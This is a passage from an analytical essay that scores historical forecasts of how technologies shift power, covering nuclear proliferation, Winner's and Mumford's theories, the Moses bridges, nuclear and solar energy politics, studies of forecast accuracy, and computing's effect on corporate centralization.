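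*Atom Bomb* (1945), an editorial published in the magazine The Nation less than two weeks after Hiroshima, predicted that "every nation equipped for research and modern production" would soon be able to make and deliver atomic bombs. Orwell wrote roughly the opposite two months later. Both were partly right, since many more nations became able to build a bomb than chose to build one.

### Kennedy's fear and other counts

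In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) was asked whether he still had any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests. He said he was haunted by the feeling that "unless we are successful" there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then described the possibility of a president in the 1970s facing a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had the bomb. These totals included the existing four and depended on the talks failing. People often quote him less carefully, as predicting 15 to 25 new nuclear states by the 1970s, and Yusuf gives the figure in that form.

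By 1970 China had tested a bomb and Israel had probably built one, which made six nuclear states. India exploded a device in 1974, so by 1975 there were at most seven. But the talks had partly succeeded, because in August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing everywhere except underground. If that agreement met Kennedy's condition, his forecast didn't apply. If he meant a full ban, which the negotiators were then discussing, the condition wasn't met, so his forecast did apply and its numbers were far too high.

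In a presidential debate in October 1960, Kennedy said that 10, 15 or 20 nations, including China, would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, but was only the fifth nation to do so.

| Forecast | Level of power | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues, June 1945: others may overcome the American lead in three or four years | Between states | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949 | Right |
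| Franck and colleagues, June 1945: others may draw even in eight or ten years | Between states | The Soviet Union was close in bomb design by 1955, but far behind in numbers | Mixed |
| The Nation, August 1945: every modern nation will soon be able to make the bomb | Between states | Dozens probably could in time; ten have done it | Too vague: no date |
| Orwell, October 1945: once the Soviet Union has the bomb, two or three super-states will dominate and not use it on each other | Between states | Two superpowers dominated until 1991 and never used it on each other | Right |
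| Orwell, October 1945: subject peoples and oppressed classes will lose hope of revolt | Between a state and its people | Most colonies became independent within 30 years | Wrong |
| Kennedy, 1960: 10 to 20 nations will have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 | Between states | Five had tested a bomb | Wrong, if capacity means having bombs |
| Kennedy, 1963: without a test ban, 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 | Between states | At most seven | Wrong, unless the partial ban met the condition |

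Orwell gave no year for his predictions, but he expected the Soviet bomb within a few years and tied the others to it, so its arrival can serve as a rough date for them.

Kennedy's numbers were typical of the time. Yusuf reports that in February 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Kennedy that at least eight countries might get the bomb within a decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China and Israel got it within the decade, India took about a year longer, South Africa followed around 1980, and the other four never built one. In 1975 the CIA named ten further countries with both the potential and the incentive to build a bomb, but only Pakistan and South Africa went on to do so.

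According to Yusuf, every country that later built a bomb had appeared on one of these lists, but so had many that never built one. Yusuf thinks early forecasters concentrated on whether a country could build a bomb and paid too little attention to whether it wanted to. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation to build a bomb once it was physically able to. But two British analysts, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, judged in 1962 that Canada had been able to build one since 1957, though it had not done so.

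Forecasters also reacted strongly to the latest news. In 1962, Beaton and Maddox argued that the right incentives could keep capable countries from building the bomb. In 1966, after China had tested one, Beaton thought eight more countries could acquire nuclear weapons between 1975 and 1985, and listed others that might follow by 1995.

### Why the number stayed low

Cost kept the number of nuclear states low in 1945, but it explains much less of why the number is low today. Germany, Japan and Canada could all afford a bomb but don't have one, while Pakistan and North Korea have built them despite being far poorer.

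*Toward a More Proliferated World?* (Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2020) gives three other reasons: treaties, American promises to defend allies, and penalties for states that get caught.

The main treaty is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without the bomb promise not to build one and accept inspections of their nuclear plants. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to work toward disarmament. The treaty makes cheating riskier and reassures a country that its neighbors are not secretly building a bomb, which removes one reason to build its own.

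Alliances reduce a country's need for nuclear weapons by letting it rely on an ally's. American intelligence judged in 1960 that the European countries able to build a bomb would hold back as long as they trusted American protection. The United States also has leverage over the countries it protects because it can withdraw that protection. In the 1970s it discovered secret nuclear weapons work in South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on American support, and pressured both into stopping.

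It is hard to say how much each of these contributed. Countries that never wanted a bomb had little to lose by signing the treaty, so comparing members with nonmembers would exaggerate its effect. Domestic politics also mattered. Sweden had a serious weapons program but dropped it in the 1960s, partly because many Swedes opposed it.

These restraints can also weaken. Brewer and colleagues warned that America's allies were losing trust in its promises and that sanctions would become less effective. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026. In May, a Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row. France has announced that it will build more warheads and is discussing nuclear cooperation with Germany. The physics of the bomb has hardly changed, so it will not be the reason if the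 number of nuclear states rises in the next twenty years.

### Authority inside nuclear states

Nuclear weapons have not consistently made their owners more despotic or made despots harder to remove, contrary to what Orwell's rule would predict if it held within countries. The United States, Britain, France, India and Israel have had nuclear weapons for decades and still change governments by election. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it collapsed in 1991. South Africa's white minority government built six bombs, took them apart around 1990 and lost power in 1994 in the country's first election open to all races.

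Orwell's argument holds only if the dominant weapon in wars between states is also the one that rulers use at home. That was roughly true of muskets but not of nuclear weapons, because a government facing a crowd in its own capital has no use for a bomb that would destroy the city.

His rule fits conventional arms better. Hariri and Wingender found that autocracies with more advanced arms were less likely to become democratic, though they did not compare expensive weapons with cheap ones. The cheap Soviet AK-47 rifle also offers some support, since it helped guerrillas in Vietnam, Angola and elsewhere defeat much richer armies. But many of the winners then set up one-party states, so in those countries a cheap weapon helped people overthrow a government without giving them a say in the next one.

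Undemocratic rule may also make states more likely to seek the bomb. Brewer and colleagues cite research finding that dictators who hold power personally, and leaders who came to power as rebels, are more likely to seek it because they face fewer obstacles at home. If so, finding that nuclear states are less democratic would not show that the bomb made them so.

Franck and colleagues worried that nuclear weapons would give dictatorships a different advantage. They thought that without international control, the only protection would be to scatter factories and city dwellers across the country, which a government with unlimited power over its people could do more easily. The United States never moved its cities. Hydrogen bombs and missiles soon made scattering much less useful, so any such advantage lasted only a few years.

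### Mumford's two kinds of technology

The American critic Lewis Mumford proposed a much broader theory. In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964), he defined democracy as giving the whole community final authority over any part of it. He argued that two kinds of technology had existed side by side since the late Stone Age, "one authoritarian, the other democratic". He described the authoritarian kind as organized around a large system and very powerful but unstable, and the democratic kind as organized around people and weaker, but adaptable and long-lasting.

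Mumford's model of authoritarian technology was the workforce that built the pyramids, with thousands of people working under a king like parts of one machine. His democratic kind included a village of farmers and potters who made their own tools. He thought modern industry had revived the authoritarian system and made people accept it by giving them a share of the goods.

Mumford's claim that some technologies are authoritarian and others democratic is difficult to test, because he partly sorted technologies by the way people organized them. If we call railways authoritarian because managers run them from the top, we cannot use them as evidence that authoritarian technology produces authoritarian management. Railways also fit neither kind neatly, since in Pengl and colleagues' study they helped governments in some places and separatists in others.

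### Winner's distinction between required and compatible

Winner made the claim more precise in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). He argued that some technologies are flexible, and that their effect on power depends on their design. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that reduced costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost over $50,000, so only large farms could afford one. As production rose, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Apparently nobody intended this decline, and a smaller, cheaper machine might have had a different effect.

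Other technologies leave much less choice. Winner called them inherently political, meaning that they require, or strongly favor, a particular arrangement of authority. A single example of a technology working well without that arrangement disproves the claim that the technology requires it. To test whether a technology strongly favors an arrangement, we would need to compare many cases, because one exception proves little.

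Winner also distinguished a technology's effects on the people who run it from its effects on the society around them. Engels had argued in 1872 that a cotton mill needs strict discipline even if the workers own it, because the steam engine sets the pace for everyone. That argument concerns life inside the mill, and a country full of such mills might still hold free elections.

Winner's clearest example of an inherently political technology is the atomic bomb. Winner argued that because the bomb is so deadly, it needs a rigid chain of command closed to unpredictable influences, under any kind of government. Democracies then have to keep this form of control from spreading to the rest of the state.

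Every nuclear state keeps its nuclear weapons under some kind of military hierarchy, but states differ in how much they centralize the decision to use them. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, but in the 1950s President Eisenhower authorized some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. British submarine crews can fire their missiles without a code from London, and they carry a sealed letter from the prime minister telling them what to do if an attack destroys the government. Strict discipline seems necessary, but control by one person is partly a choice, because a country that fears a surprise attack has good reason to spread the authority.

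It is less clear how far the habits of nuclear command have spread beyond nuclear weapons. The historian Garry Wills argued in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the secrecy around the bomb and the president's sole control of it increased presidential power in general. That power did grow after 1945, but it had also grown quickly during the Depression and the Second World War, before any president had a bomb. The bomb's own effect can't be isolated, because there was no Cold War without it to compare.

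### The argument about the Long Island bridges

Winner's best-known example is of a flexible technology. Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads and parks, put about 200 low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, some with only nine feet of clearance at the curb. Relying on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, Winner wrote that Moses wanted to keep out 12-foot-tall buses, and so keep the poor and Black New Yorkers who would have ridden them from reaching his park at Jones Beach.

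The sociologist Bernward Joerges objected in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) that the story is largely a legend. The law already barred buses and trucks from parkways, low bridges were common on such roads elsewhere in the country, and higher ones would have cost more. Buses could also reach the beach by other roads, and Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper produced a timetable for buses to Jones Beach in an article that year. Joerges concluded that a bridge has no politics of its own and that its effect depends on the rules and authority around it.

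One reply is that Moses may have wanted low bridges because laws can change. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who worked closely with him, told Caro that Moses expected politicians to try to allow buses someday and knew that a bridge is hard to tear down once built. In 2017 the historian Thomas Campanella measured the bridges on one of Moses's Long Island parkways and found an average clearance of about 108 inches, compared with about 122 and 123 on two parkways north of the city. Moses's bridges were therefore unusually low, but a 12-foot (144-inch) bus would not have fit under a bridge of average clearance on any of the three roads.

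Moses may well have meant to exclude people, but his bridges probably did little to exclude them, since the law already did. Winner's general point about design still holds, because it doesn't depend on Moses. Steps at building entrances kept people in wheelchairs out of public life for generations, mostly without anyone intending it.

### Reactors and freedom

In *Rays of Hope* (1977), which Winner quotes, the American environmentalist Denis Hayes wrote that building more nuclear power plants "must lead society toward authoritarianism", and that relying safely on nuclear power as the main source of energy might be possible only in a totalitarian state. He considered dispersed solar power more compatible with equality, freedom and cultural variety than nuclear power.

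The strongest argument that nuclear reactors would centralize power concerned plutonium, which they produce as they run. People in the 1970s expected uranium to run short and planned to recycle plutonium as fuel. A thief who stole enough of it could make a bomb. The legal scholar Russell Ayres argued in 1975 that governments would respond with background checks, informers and wiretaps, and that after a theft the case for searching the whole country would be overwhelming. Each measure would look reasonable given the danger, so a police state could develop without any official wanting one.

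Some of this did happen. In 1976 Britain expanded the powers of the armed police who guard its nuclear sites. The same year, West German intelligence bugged the home of Klaus Traube, a manager in the company developing a plutonium-producing reactor, whom it wrongly suspected of helping terrorists. But a magazine exposed the bugging in 1977, and the scandal helped force the interior minister to resign the following year.

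Hayes's larger prediction failed. France, which gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors and recycles plutonium, meets both his condition and Ayres's but is still a democracy. So are Slovakia, which gets around 60 percent of its electricity from nuclear power, and Finland and Czechia, which get around 40 percent. South Korea was getting about half of its electricity from reactors when its military rulers gave way to an elected government in the late 1980s. China, the largest dictatorship, gets only about 5 percent of its electricity from nuclear power.

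Voters could also reject nuclear power. In 1978, a year after Hayes's book came out, Austrians voted against opening a completed nuclear plant. Italy closed its reactors after a 1987 referendum, and Germany shut down its last three in 2023.

Under the scoring rule, Hayes's forecast is too vague because he gave no date. But he said that nuclear power "must" have this effect, and nearly fifty years of French elections are strong evidence against that. Nuclear power could still cause a modest loss of freedom that the comparison hides, because rich countries build more reactors and are also more likely to be democracies. France decided on its huge building program in 1974 with little parliamentary debate, and its citizens have had less influence over nuclear policy than over most other issues. Reactors seem to need guards, secrecy and a powerful group of experts, but those arrangements have mostly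 stayed within the nuclear industry.

### Who gains from solar power

In 1980 Winner was more cautious than Hayes about solar power, and predicted that its social effects would depend on the particular equipment and the institutions built around it. Raman (2021), in *Can Renewable Energy Artifacts have a Global Politics?*, thinks events have confirmed this prediction. The cost of solar panels fell by 82 percent in a decade, but much of the growth has been in industrial-scale plants that have little in common with the community projects early supporters imagined.

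A solar panel works about equally well on a roof or in a desert, so people can choose the size of the installation, which they can't do with a conventional reactor. But developers of large plants buy equipment in bulk and need less labor per panel, so their electricity is much cheaper to produce. In the United States, large plants generated about 70 percent of solar electricity in 2024, according to the Energy Information Administration. In China, the National Energy Administration counted 277 gigawatts of new solar capacity that year, about 159 in large plants and 118 in smaller installations, many of them on roofs.

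The Chinese figures are also awkward for Hayes, but a single country does not refute him, because he said only that dispersed solar power was more compatible with freedom. China, a one-party state, added more than half of the world's new solar capacity in 2024, and more rooftop panels than any democracy. In 2021, its government chose 676 counties for a rooftop program, and large state-owned companies took many of the contracts. A farmer whose roof carries a state company's panels may earn some rent, but gains no control over the electricity. Testing Hayes's claim would require a natural experiment with rooftop solar.

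Pakistan offers some evidence for Hayes's view. In 2024 it imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels, many of them bought by households, farms and factories because of high electricity prices and power cuts. These customers now depend less on the national grid and can bargain with it or leave. Those who can't afford panels may pay more, since fewer customers remain to cover the cost of the power plants. Power has therefore spread from the utilities to people with some savings and a suitable roof of their own.

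Nearly all of Pakistan's panels came from China. The International Energy Agency reported in 2022 that China had more than 80 percent of the world's capacity at every stage of making solar panels, and that a single factory made one in seven of the world's panels. Solar power has helped concentrate power in manufacturing, even where it has spread power among electricity users.

How much political power China gains from selling solar panels depends on what would happen if it stopped. A country that loses its gas supply faces shortages within weeks, while one that can't buy new panels can keep using its existing ones for 25 years or more. The more immediate risk may come from inverters, the devices that convert a panel's output for use on the grid. Manufacturers can often update them or switch them off over the internet, and in 2024 Lithuania passed a law to block Chinese companies from remotely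 controlling its larger solar plants. The supply of nuclear fuel is also concentrated, with Russia holding over 40 percent of the world's capacity to enrich uranium.

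## Checks on old technology forecasts, from the 1970s to the 2000s

The forecasts that people remember are a poor guide to how well people usually predict, because of survivorship bias. Starting in the 1970s, a few researchers collected large numbers of old forecasts and checked how they turned out. None set out to study whether technologies centralize or spread power, but that is a question about a technology's effects, which seem to be harder to predict than inventions.

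### American predictions from 1890 to 1940

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976), the historian George Wise compared Americans' predictions from those years with what happened. He found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Counting those still "coming true" was generous, since even the newest predictions were more than 30 years old. Predictions that things would stay the same did about as well as predictions of change, so a forecaster could not have done much better just by being cautious.

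Knowing a lot about a technology helped forecasters little in Wise's study of published predictions. Armstrong (1980), in *The Seer-Sucker Theory*, a review of research on expert forecasting, reports that Wise used 1,556 predictions about social, technological, economic and political changes, and that people with experience in the relevant field did slightly better than outsiders. Wise's own summary is less favorable to experts, describing accuracy as at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to specific expertise.

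Armstrong suggests that experts tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to discover the rule by proposing other sequences. Many guessed "add two" and tested only sequences that fit their guess, such as 8, 10, 12. The real rule was any three increasing numbers, and only about a quarter found it. An engineer who believes telephones disperse cities could make the same mistake by noticing every new suburb and ignoring the new office towers downtown.

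Wise also found that predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. With 1,556 predictions, even a small gap can be statistically significant. If half of them concerned effects, a difference of about five percentage points would pass the usual test.

Some of the gap may be automatic, because a prediction about a machine's effects fails if nobody builds the machine, however well the forecaster understands society. Suppose a forecaster has a 45 percent chance of being right that a machine will exist, and an 80 percent chance of being right about its effect if it does. The prediction about the effect then comes true only 36 percent of the time (0.45 × 0.8). For a machine that already exists, only the second probability matters, and it may be much higher than the overall record suggests.

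The historian Jill Lepore saw the same pattern in a 1968 book in which experts described the world of 2018. Lepore concluded that most of the machines they expected now exist, but that the consequences were "wildly different from those anticipated in 1968" (quoted in *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?*, 2018). This is one reader's impression of one book, so it is weaker evidence than Wise's count. But two of the contributors seem to have seen the problem at the time. One of them, J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, correctly expected pictures, text and the remote control of computers to become almost as universal as telephone calls, but added, "What all this will do to the world I cannot guess."

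The other was Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT. Pool expected that by 2018 a researcher at a computer would be able to combine people's store purchases with their school and social security records. He asked whether the researcher would have the legal right to do so, but declined to answer.

### Who foresaw what the telephone would do

In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), Pool later studied predictions made between the telephone's invention in 1876 and the Second World War, and asked how the better forecasters had reached theirs. *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002), which applied Pool's approach to 244 early predictions about the internet, reports his main finding that the best telephone forecasters had considered the technology and the market together, but few forecasters had analyzed the market at all.

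In a letter to British investors in March 1878, when many telephones still came in pairs joined by a single wire, Alexander Graham Bell predicted that wires would run from homes, shops and factories to a central office, which could connect any two of them. He also predicted that wires would later join the offices in different cities. Connecting 1,000 customers directly to one another takes 499,500 lines, while connecting each to a central office takes 1,000. Bell also had reason to think people would pay, since they already paid for gas and water delivered through similar networks. His prediction was not purely foresight, because he wanted the investors' money and his associates were in a position to build what he described.

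William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, is the usual example of a bad forecaster. In 1879 he told a parliamentary committee that Britain needed the telephone less than America did because it had plenty of messenger boys. He was wrong in the long run, but he had considered the market, and telephones did spread much more slowly in Britain than in America. He apparently went wrong by assuming that messenger boys would stay cheap and telephones would not improve much, so a forecast has to consider how the market might change as well as its current state.

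Journalists and reformers predicted that the telephone would defeat crime, but the people who built the telephone system and policing experts did not. Shopkeepers could now call the police, but criminals could make calls too. In the 1920s Roy Olmstead ran a large illegal liquor business in Seattle by telephone. Federal agents tapped the lines, and in 1928 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction, ruling that they had not needed a warrant. The Court reversed that rule in 1967. The telephone strengthened both the smugglers and the government, and how much the government gained depended partly on how the courts ruled.

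### Skyscrapers, suburbs and head offices

People disagreed about whether the telephone concentrated cities or dispersed them. John J. Carty, AT&T's chief engineer, argued in 1908 that skyscrapers would be impossible without the telephone, because the elevators needed for messengers would leave too little room for offices. *The Story In The Telephone*, an early article in praise of the American telephone service, makes the same claim but also credits the telephone and the trolley with making suburban wasteland fit for homes.

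Both claims explained things that had already happened, so neither was a forecast. Casson, in *The History of the Telephone* (1910), agreed about the skyscraper but was more careful about cities as a whole. Thirty-four years after the telephone's invention, he wrote in the chapter *Notable Users of the Telephone* that whether it did more to concentrate or to scatter population "is a question that has not yet been examined." Pool, looking back in the 1970s, complained that historians and social scientists had still produced few significant analyses of the telephone's social effects, and we can't properly score forecasts of effects that nobody has measured.

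In *Anticipations* (1901), the novelist H. G. Wells predicted that a Londoner in the year 2000 might be able to choose almost any part of southern England as a suburb. He based this mainly on faster transport, but also expected business people to bargain from home by telephone. By 2000 some people did commute to London from a hundred miles away, though most workers lived much closer, so the forecast was at best partly right. It also concerned where people would live, and workers can move to the country and work by telephone while their employers in London keep control.

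A technology can disperse people without dispersing authority, though the two are easy to confuse. Before the telephone, a manufacturer usually kept an office at the factory. Afterwards the owner could move the office downtown, near banks and customers, and put the factory on cheap land miles away. This dispersed jobs while letting one person supervise them from the center.

The clearest early example of telephones centralizing authority is the Battle of Mukden in 1905, where, Casson writes, Japanese troops laid telephone wire as they advanced against the Russians. Field Marshal Oyama sat ten miles behind the firing line, connected to five generals, who were each connected to three divisions. The commander of an earlier army that size would have had to leave far more decisions to his generals. But the wire also carried reports back, and a regiment could use it to ask for help or argue with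 an order.

Bell's successful forecast did not cover who would own the network. After his main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies and farmers' cooperatives set up their own lines, and by 1907 they had about half of American telephones. AT&T then bought many of them and became a regulated near-monopoly, until an antitrust settlement broke it up in 1984. Telephone networks used central offices throughout, as Bell had forecast, but patents, mergers and lawsuits repeatedly changed how centralized the market was.

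### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought "very likely" in the last third of the century. Albright (2002) checked the whole list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, rather than picking out only the best or silliest items.

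*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Albright judged the forecasts' accuracy. Eight people with backgrounds in science and industry independently scored each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good one that had come true, a 3 one that might still happen, a 4 simply wrong, and a 5 "What were they thinking?" Albright averaged the eight scores and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower.

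About 45 percent of Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts passed. The best-rated included cheap, high-capacity communication around the world, widespread business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the list, so Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident. Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds that imply a chance of about 17 to 83 percent for each. If they thought each of the first hundred was likelier than any of these, they must have given each one a chance above 83 percent.

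Accuracy varied widely across the nine fields into which Albright divided the list. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with 50 percent or less in every other field, including defense, health and transportation. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, later found a similar advantage for forecasts about computers and robots in a different set, but could not explain it from their data.

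Albright's explanation is that computing became steadily more capable and cheaper for decades. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, a pace he later revised to every two years. If the cost of a calculation halved every two years, computing that cost $1 million in 1967 would have cost about $11 in 2000. A forecaster who trusted this trend could be fairly sure that ordinary businesses would have computers, without knowing who would invent them or how.

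We can't tell from costs alone who will gain power. Calculations that are 93,000 times cheaper let a family keep its accounts on a home computer and let a government keep a file on every family. Two of Kahn and Wiener's hundred items came close to this subject. For one, Kahn and Wiener listed new techniques for the surveillance and control of people and organizations, but didn't specify who would use them. The other was the "centralization (or automatic interconnection)" of personal and business records in computers. That forecast would be correct if the police ran a single national database or if a thousand databases had different owners who exchanged records, though these would distribute power very differently.

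This is normal in the field. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines technology forecasting to include a technology's invention, timing, performance and rate of spread, but not its effects on society.

Kahn and Wiener were right that satellites would broadcast television directly to homes. In September 1993 the media owner Rupert Murdoch, who had just bought control of a satellite broadcaster in Asia, went further, saying that advances in telecommunications were a threat to totalitarian governments everywhere. The next month China banned most private satellite dishes. In 1994 Murdoch's company dropped BBC news from its broadcasts to China. Murdoch understood what satellites could do, but he underestimated how easily a government could find a dish on a roof or pressure a broadcaster that wanted to do business in its country.

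### How much depends on the grading

Under Albright's pass mark, the results depend heavily on the judges' individual scores. If seven judges gave a forecast a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, it would average 2.125 and fail. But if four gave it a 1 and four gave it a 3, it would average exactly 2 and pass, even though half the panel thought it had not happened. The judges disagreed a good deal, mostly over vague items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Muehlhauser also points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely each item was, so we can't tell which correct forecasts were impressive and which were obvious.

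In the mid-1990s, an unnamed analyst at the US National Security Agency, writing in the agency's *Dealing with the Future*, gave school grades to 13 inventions that a telecommunications expert had predicted in 1971 would have a "shattering effect" on society by about 1990. The reported average was 2.07 out of 4, just above a C. It includes low marks for three important technologies that the expert had missed or barely mentioned: fiber optics, cellular networks and packet switching, the method the internet uses to send data. The printed grades for the original 13 average about 2.5. Wise and Albright, by contrast, started from predictions that people had made, so they could not take off marks for what everyone had overlooked.

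The analyst also gave an A to the 1971 expert's forecast for communications satellites. The expert had expected them to have an enormous impact on education and had stressed the links they gave poor countries. The analyst noted that rich countries used most of the capacity and that very little of it went to education anywhere. So the A was for predicting the technology, even though the expert was largely wrong about who would benefit.

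*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser's later review for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, concludes that it is difficult to learn much from past long-range forecasts, partly because many are too imprecise to judge. Bryce Space and Technology, which Open Philanthropy hired to score long-term forecasts, found a more favorable result. The forecasts it scored were more accurate than an uninformed guess, even when made more than 20 years ahead.

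The samples have problems too. Wise could use only published predictions, and newspapers rarely publish the expectations of ordinary people. Albright's hundred forecasts all came from one famous book, so they were not independent tests. Many of the successful computing forecasts may reflect a single correct assumption, that computers would keep getting cheaper.

### From effects in general to power

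These studies give good reason to put less trust in forecasts about who will gain power than in forecasts about which machines people will build. They don't show whether forecasts about power are better or worse than other forecasts of effects. Wise's results for effects combine many kinds of change. A forecaster might be good at predicting which jobs a machine will replace but bad at predicting whether workers or owners will gain from it.

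We also can't apply the percentages directly to forecasts about power. Such a forecast often has only two possible directions, so if power clearly moved one way, a coin toss would be right half the time. That is better than Kahn and Wiener's 45 percent, but their task was harder because a specific invention can fail to appear for many reasons. A fair test of forecasts about power would need a large sample not selected for fame, a stated level and date for each forecast, and a comparison with simple guesses.

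It would also help if forecasters gave probabilities. In *What Next?*, a talk about Pool's legacy, Etheredge (1997) recalls Pool's example of three possible outcomes with chances of 30, 30 and 40 percent. Pool said he would predict the third, and also predict that he was wrong. If those were the chances that a technology would centralize power, spread it or hardly change it, an excellent forecaster who named the most likely outcome would still be wrong 60 percent of the time.

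According to Etheredge, Pool himself forecast in one of his last writings that new communications technology and policy would begin changing "unnatural institutions" such as the nation-state, large bureaucracies and giant cities. Etheredge gives no date for any of these changes, so the forecast is too vague to score.

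## Computers and the internet, from the 1950s to today

Large bureaucracies, which Pool expected communications technology to change, were among the first buyers of computers. An IBM 650, one of the most common models of the late 1950s, rented for more than $3,000 a month, which few customers other than governments, universities and big companies could afford. Early forecasts of how computers would affect power therefore often dealt with power inside these organizations.

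### The end of the middle manager

In 1958 two American business professors, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler, predicted in the Harvard Business Review article "Management in the 1980's" that computers would recentralize large companies. Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993) explain in *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* that such forecasts were based on the idea that middle managers mostly carried information between the top of a company and its operations. A computer could do that work instead, so top managers would make more of the decisions themselves. The company would look like an hourglass, with a few senior managers above a narrow middle and many clerks and supervisors below.

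Leavitt (1963), in *The Manager Of Tomorrow*, expected that in 10 or 15 years more information would collect in central places, so managers would make more big decisions and fewer small, scattered ones. But he also thought companies would reorganize so often that people would care much less about who reported to whom, which is hard to reconcile with tighter control from the top.

For a long time, little of what was forecast in 1958 happened. Scott Morton and Rockart (1983), in *Implications of Changes in Information Technology for Corporate Strategy*, wrote that almost 25 years of research had produced little evidence for the forecast. They were not surprised, because companies had used computers first for accounting and then for orders and factory schedules. Doing the same paperwork faster gives companies little reason to change who makes decisions. *Slimming Management's Midriff*, a chapter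 by the management writer Peter Drucker, recalls a widely quoted article that had declared middle management obsolete thirty years earlier. In many companies, middle management had since grown three or four times faster than sales.

By the late 1980s the forecast looked more accurate. Companies were laying off managers, and by one estimate that Pinsonneault and Kraemer cite, computers had eliminated about two million American middle-management jobs, almost a third of the total. But recession and foreign competition also gave these companies reasons to cut jobs.

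Studies of individual organizations produced conflicting results on whether computers centralize authority. Whisler interviewed people at 19 insurance companies and found that computers removed levels of management and moved decisions to higher levels. Another researcher studied 254 city, county and state governments and found that automation was associated with more levels of management and more authority at the lower ones. At a shoe manufacturer, new systems cut clerical staff by 17 percent but increased the number of managers by more than 22 percent.

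A study of 110 manufacturing companies in New Jersey suggests why the results differed. Companies with computers at their plants tended to let the plants decide more, while those with a computer elsewhere, usually at head office, tended to centralize. But companies that already trusted their plant managers may have been readier to buy them computers, so the computer's location could be a result of decentralization rather than a cause. Pinsonneault and Kraemer conclude that whoever controls the computers uses them to gain power, with top managers cutting middle management and middle managers expanding it. German radio similarly helped whichever government ran it. Pinsonneault and Kraemer tested their own conclusion in only a single case study.

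### Knowing and asking

Most of these studies treated the computer as one technology. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2010) argues that it combines two, with opposite effects on who makes decisions. An employee who meets a problem must either know the answer or ask someone higher up. Databases help employees find the answer and decide for themselves, while networks make it easier to pass the problem up to a manager.

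In a simplified version of their model, a company leaves a type of decision with the plant manager if

a < n × h

Here a is the yearly cost of giving the plant manager the knowledge to decide, n is how many times a year the decision comes up, and h is the cost of asking head office each time. If a is $1,000, n is 20 and h is $80, asking would cost $1,600 a year, so the plant manager decides. If email then cuts h to $30, asking costs only $600 a year and the decision moves to head office. If a new database then cuts a to $400, less than the $600 for asking, the decision moves back to the plant manager.

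They tested this with a telephone survey of plant managers at nearly 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. Interviewers asked how much each manager could invest without permission, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. A separate database recorded each firm's technology. They measured information technology by the use of enterprise resource planning (ERP), software that puts a company's orders, stocks and finances in one shared system. They measured communication technology by the use of leased lines that connect a company's sites.

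Plant managers had 0.116 standard deviations more autonomy in firms with enterprise resource planning (ERP) software and 0.110 less in firms with networks, after controlling for size, industry, country and education. The effects are small and nearly cancel out in firms that have both. If the model is right, these opposite effects could help explain why studies of "computers" in general had disagreed for thirty years.

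Firms that trust their plant managers might be more likely to buy ERP, so Bloom and colleagues used distance from Walldorf, the German town where the ERP company SAP began, as an instrument. They mention distance from Wittenberg as a precedent. Zhao's objection to such distances applies here too, though distance from Walldorf predicted who bought SAP's software but not who bought its rivals'. For networks, they used national differences in the price of leased lines. In one version of this test, ERP raised autonomy by about 2.0 standard deviations and networks lowered it by about 3.0, more than ten times the effects in a direct comparison of similar firms. Effects that large are hard to believe, so the directions are more reliable than the sizes. Their published 2014 article reports the same directions.

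A plant manager can make more decisions and still be supervised just as closely. In a separate survey of 431 firms, about three-quarters of the technology managers said enterprise resource planning (ERP) software gave top management more and better information. Head office can let a plant buy its own machines partly because it will see the results within days.

### A computer of one's own

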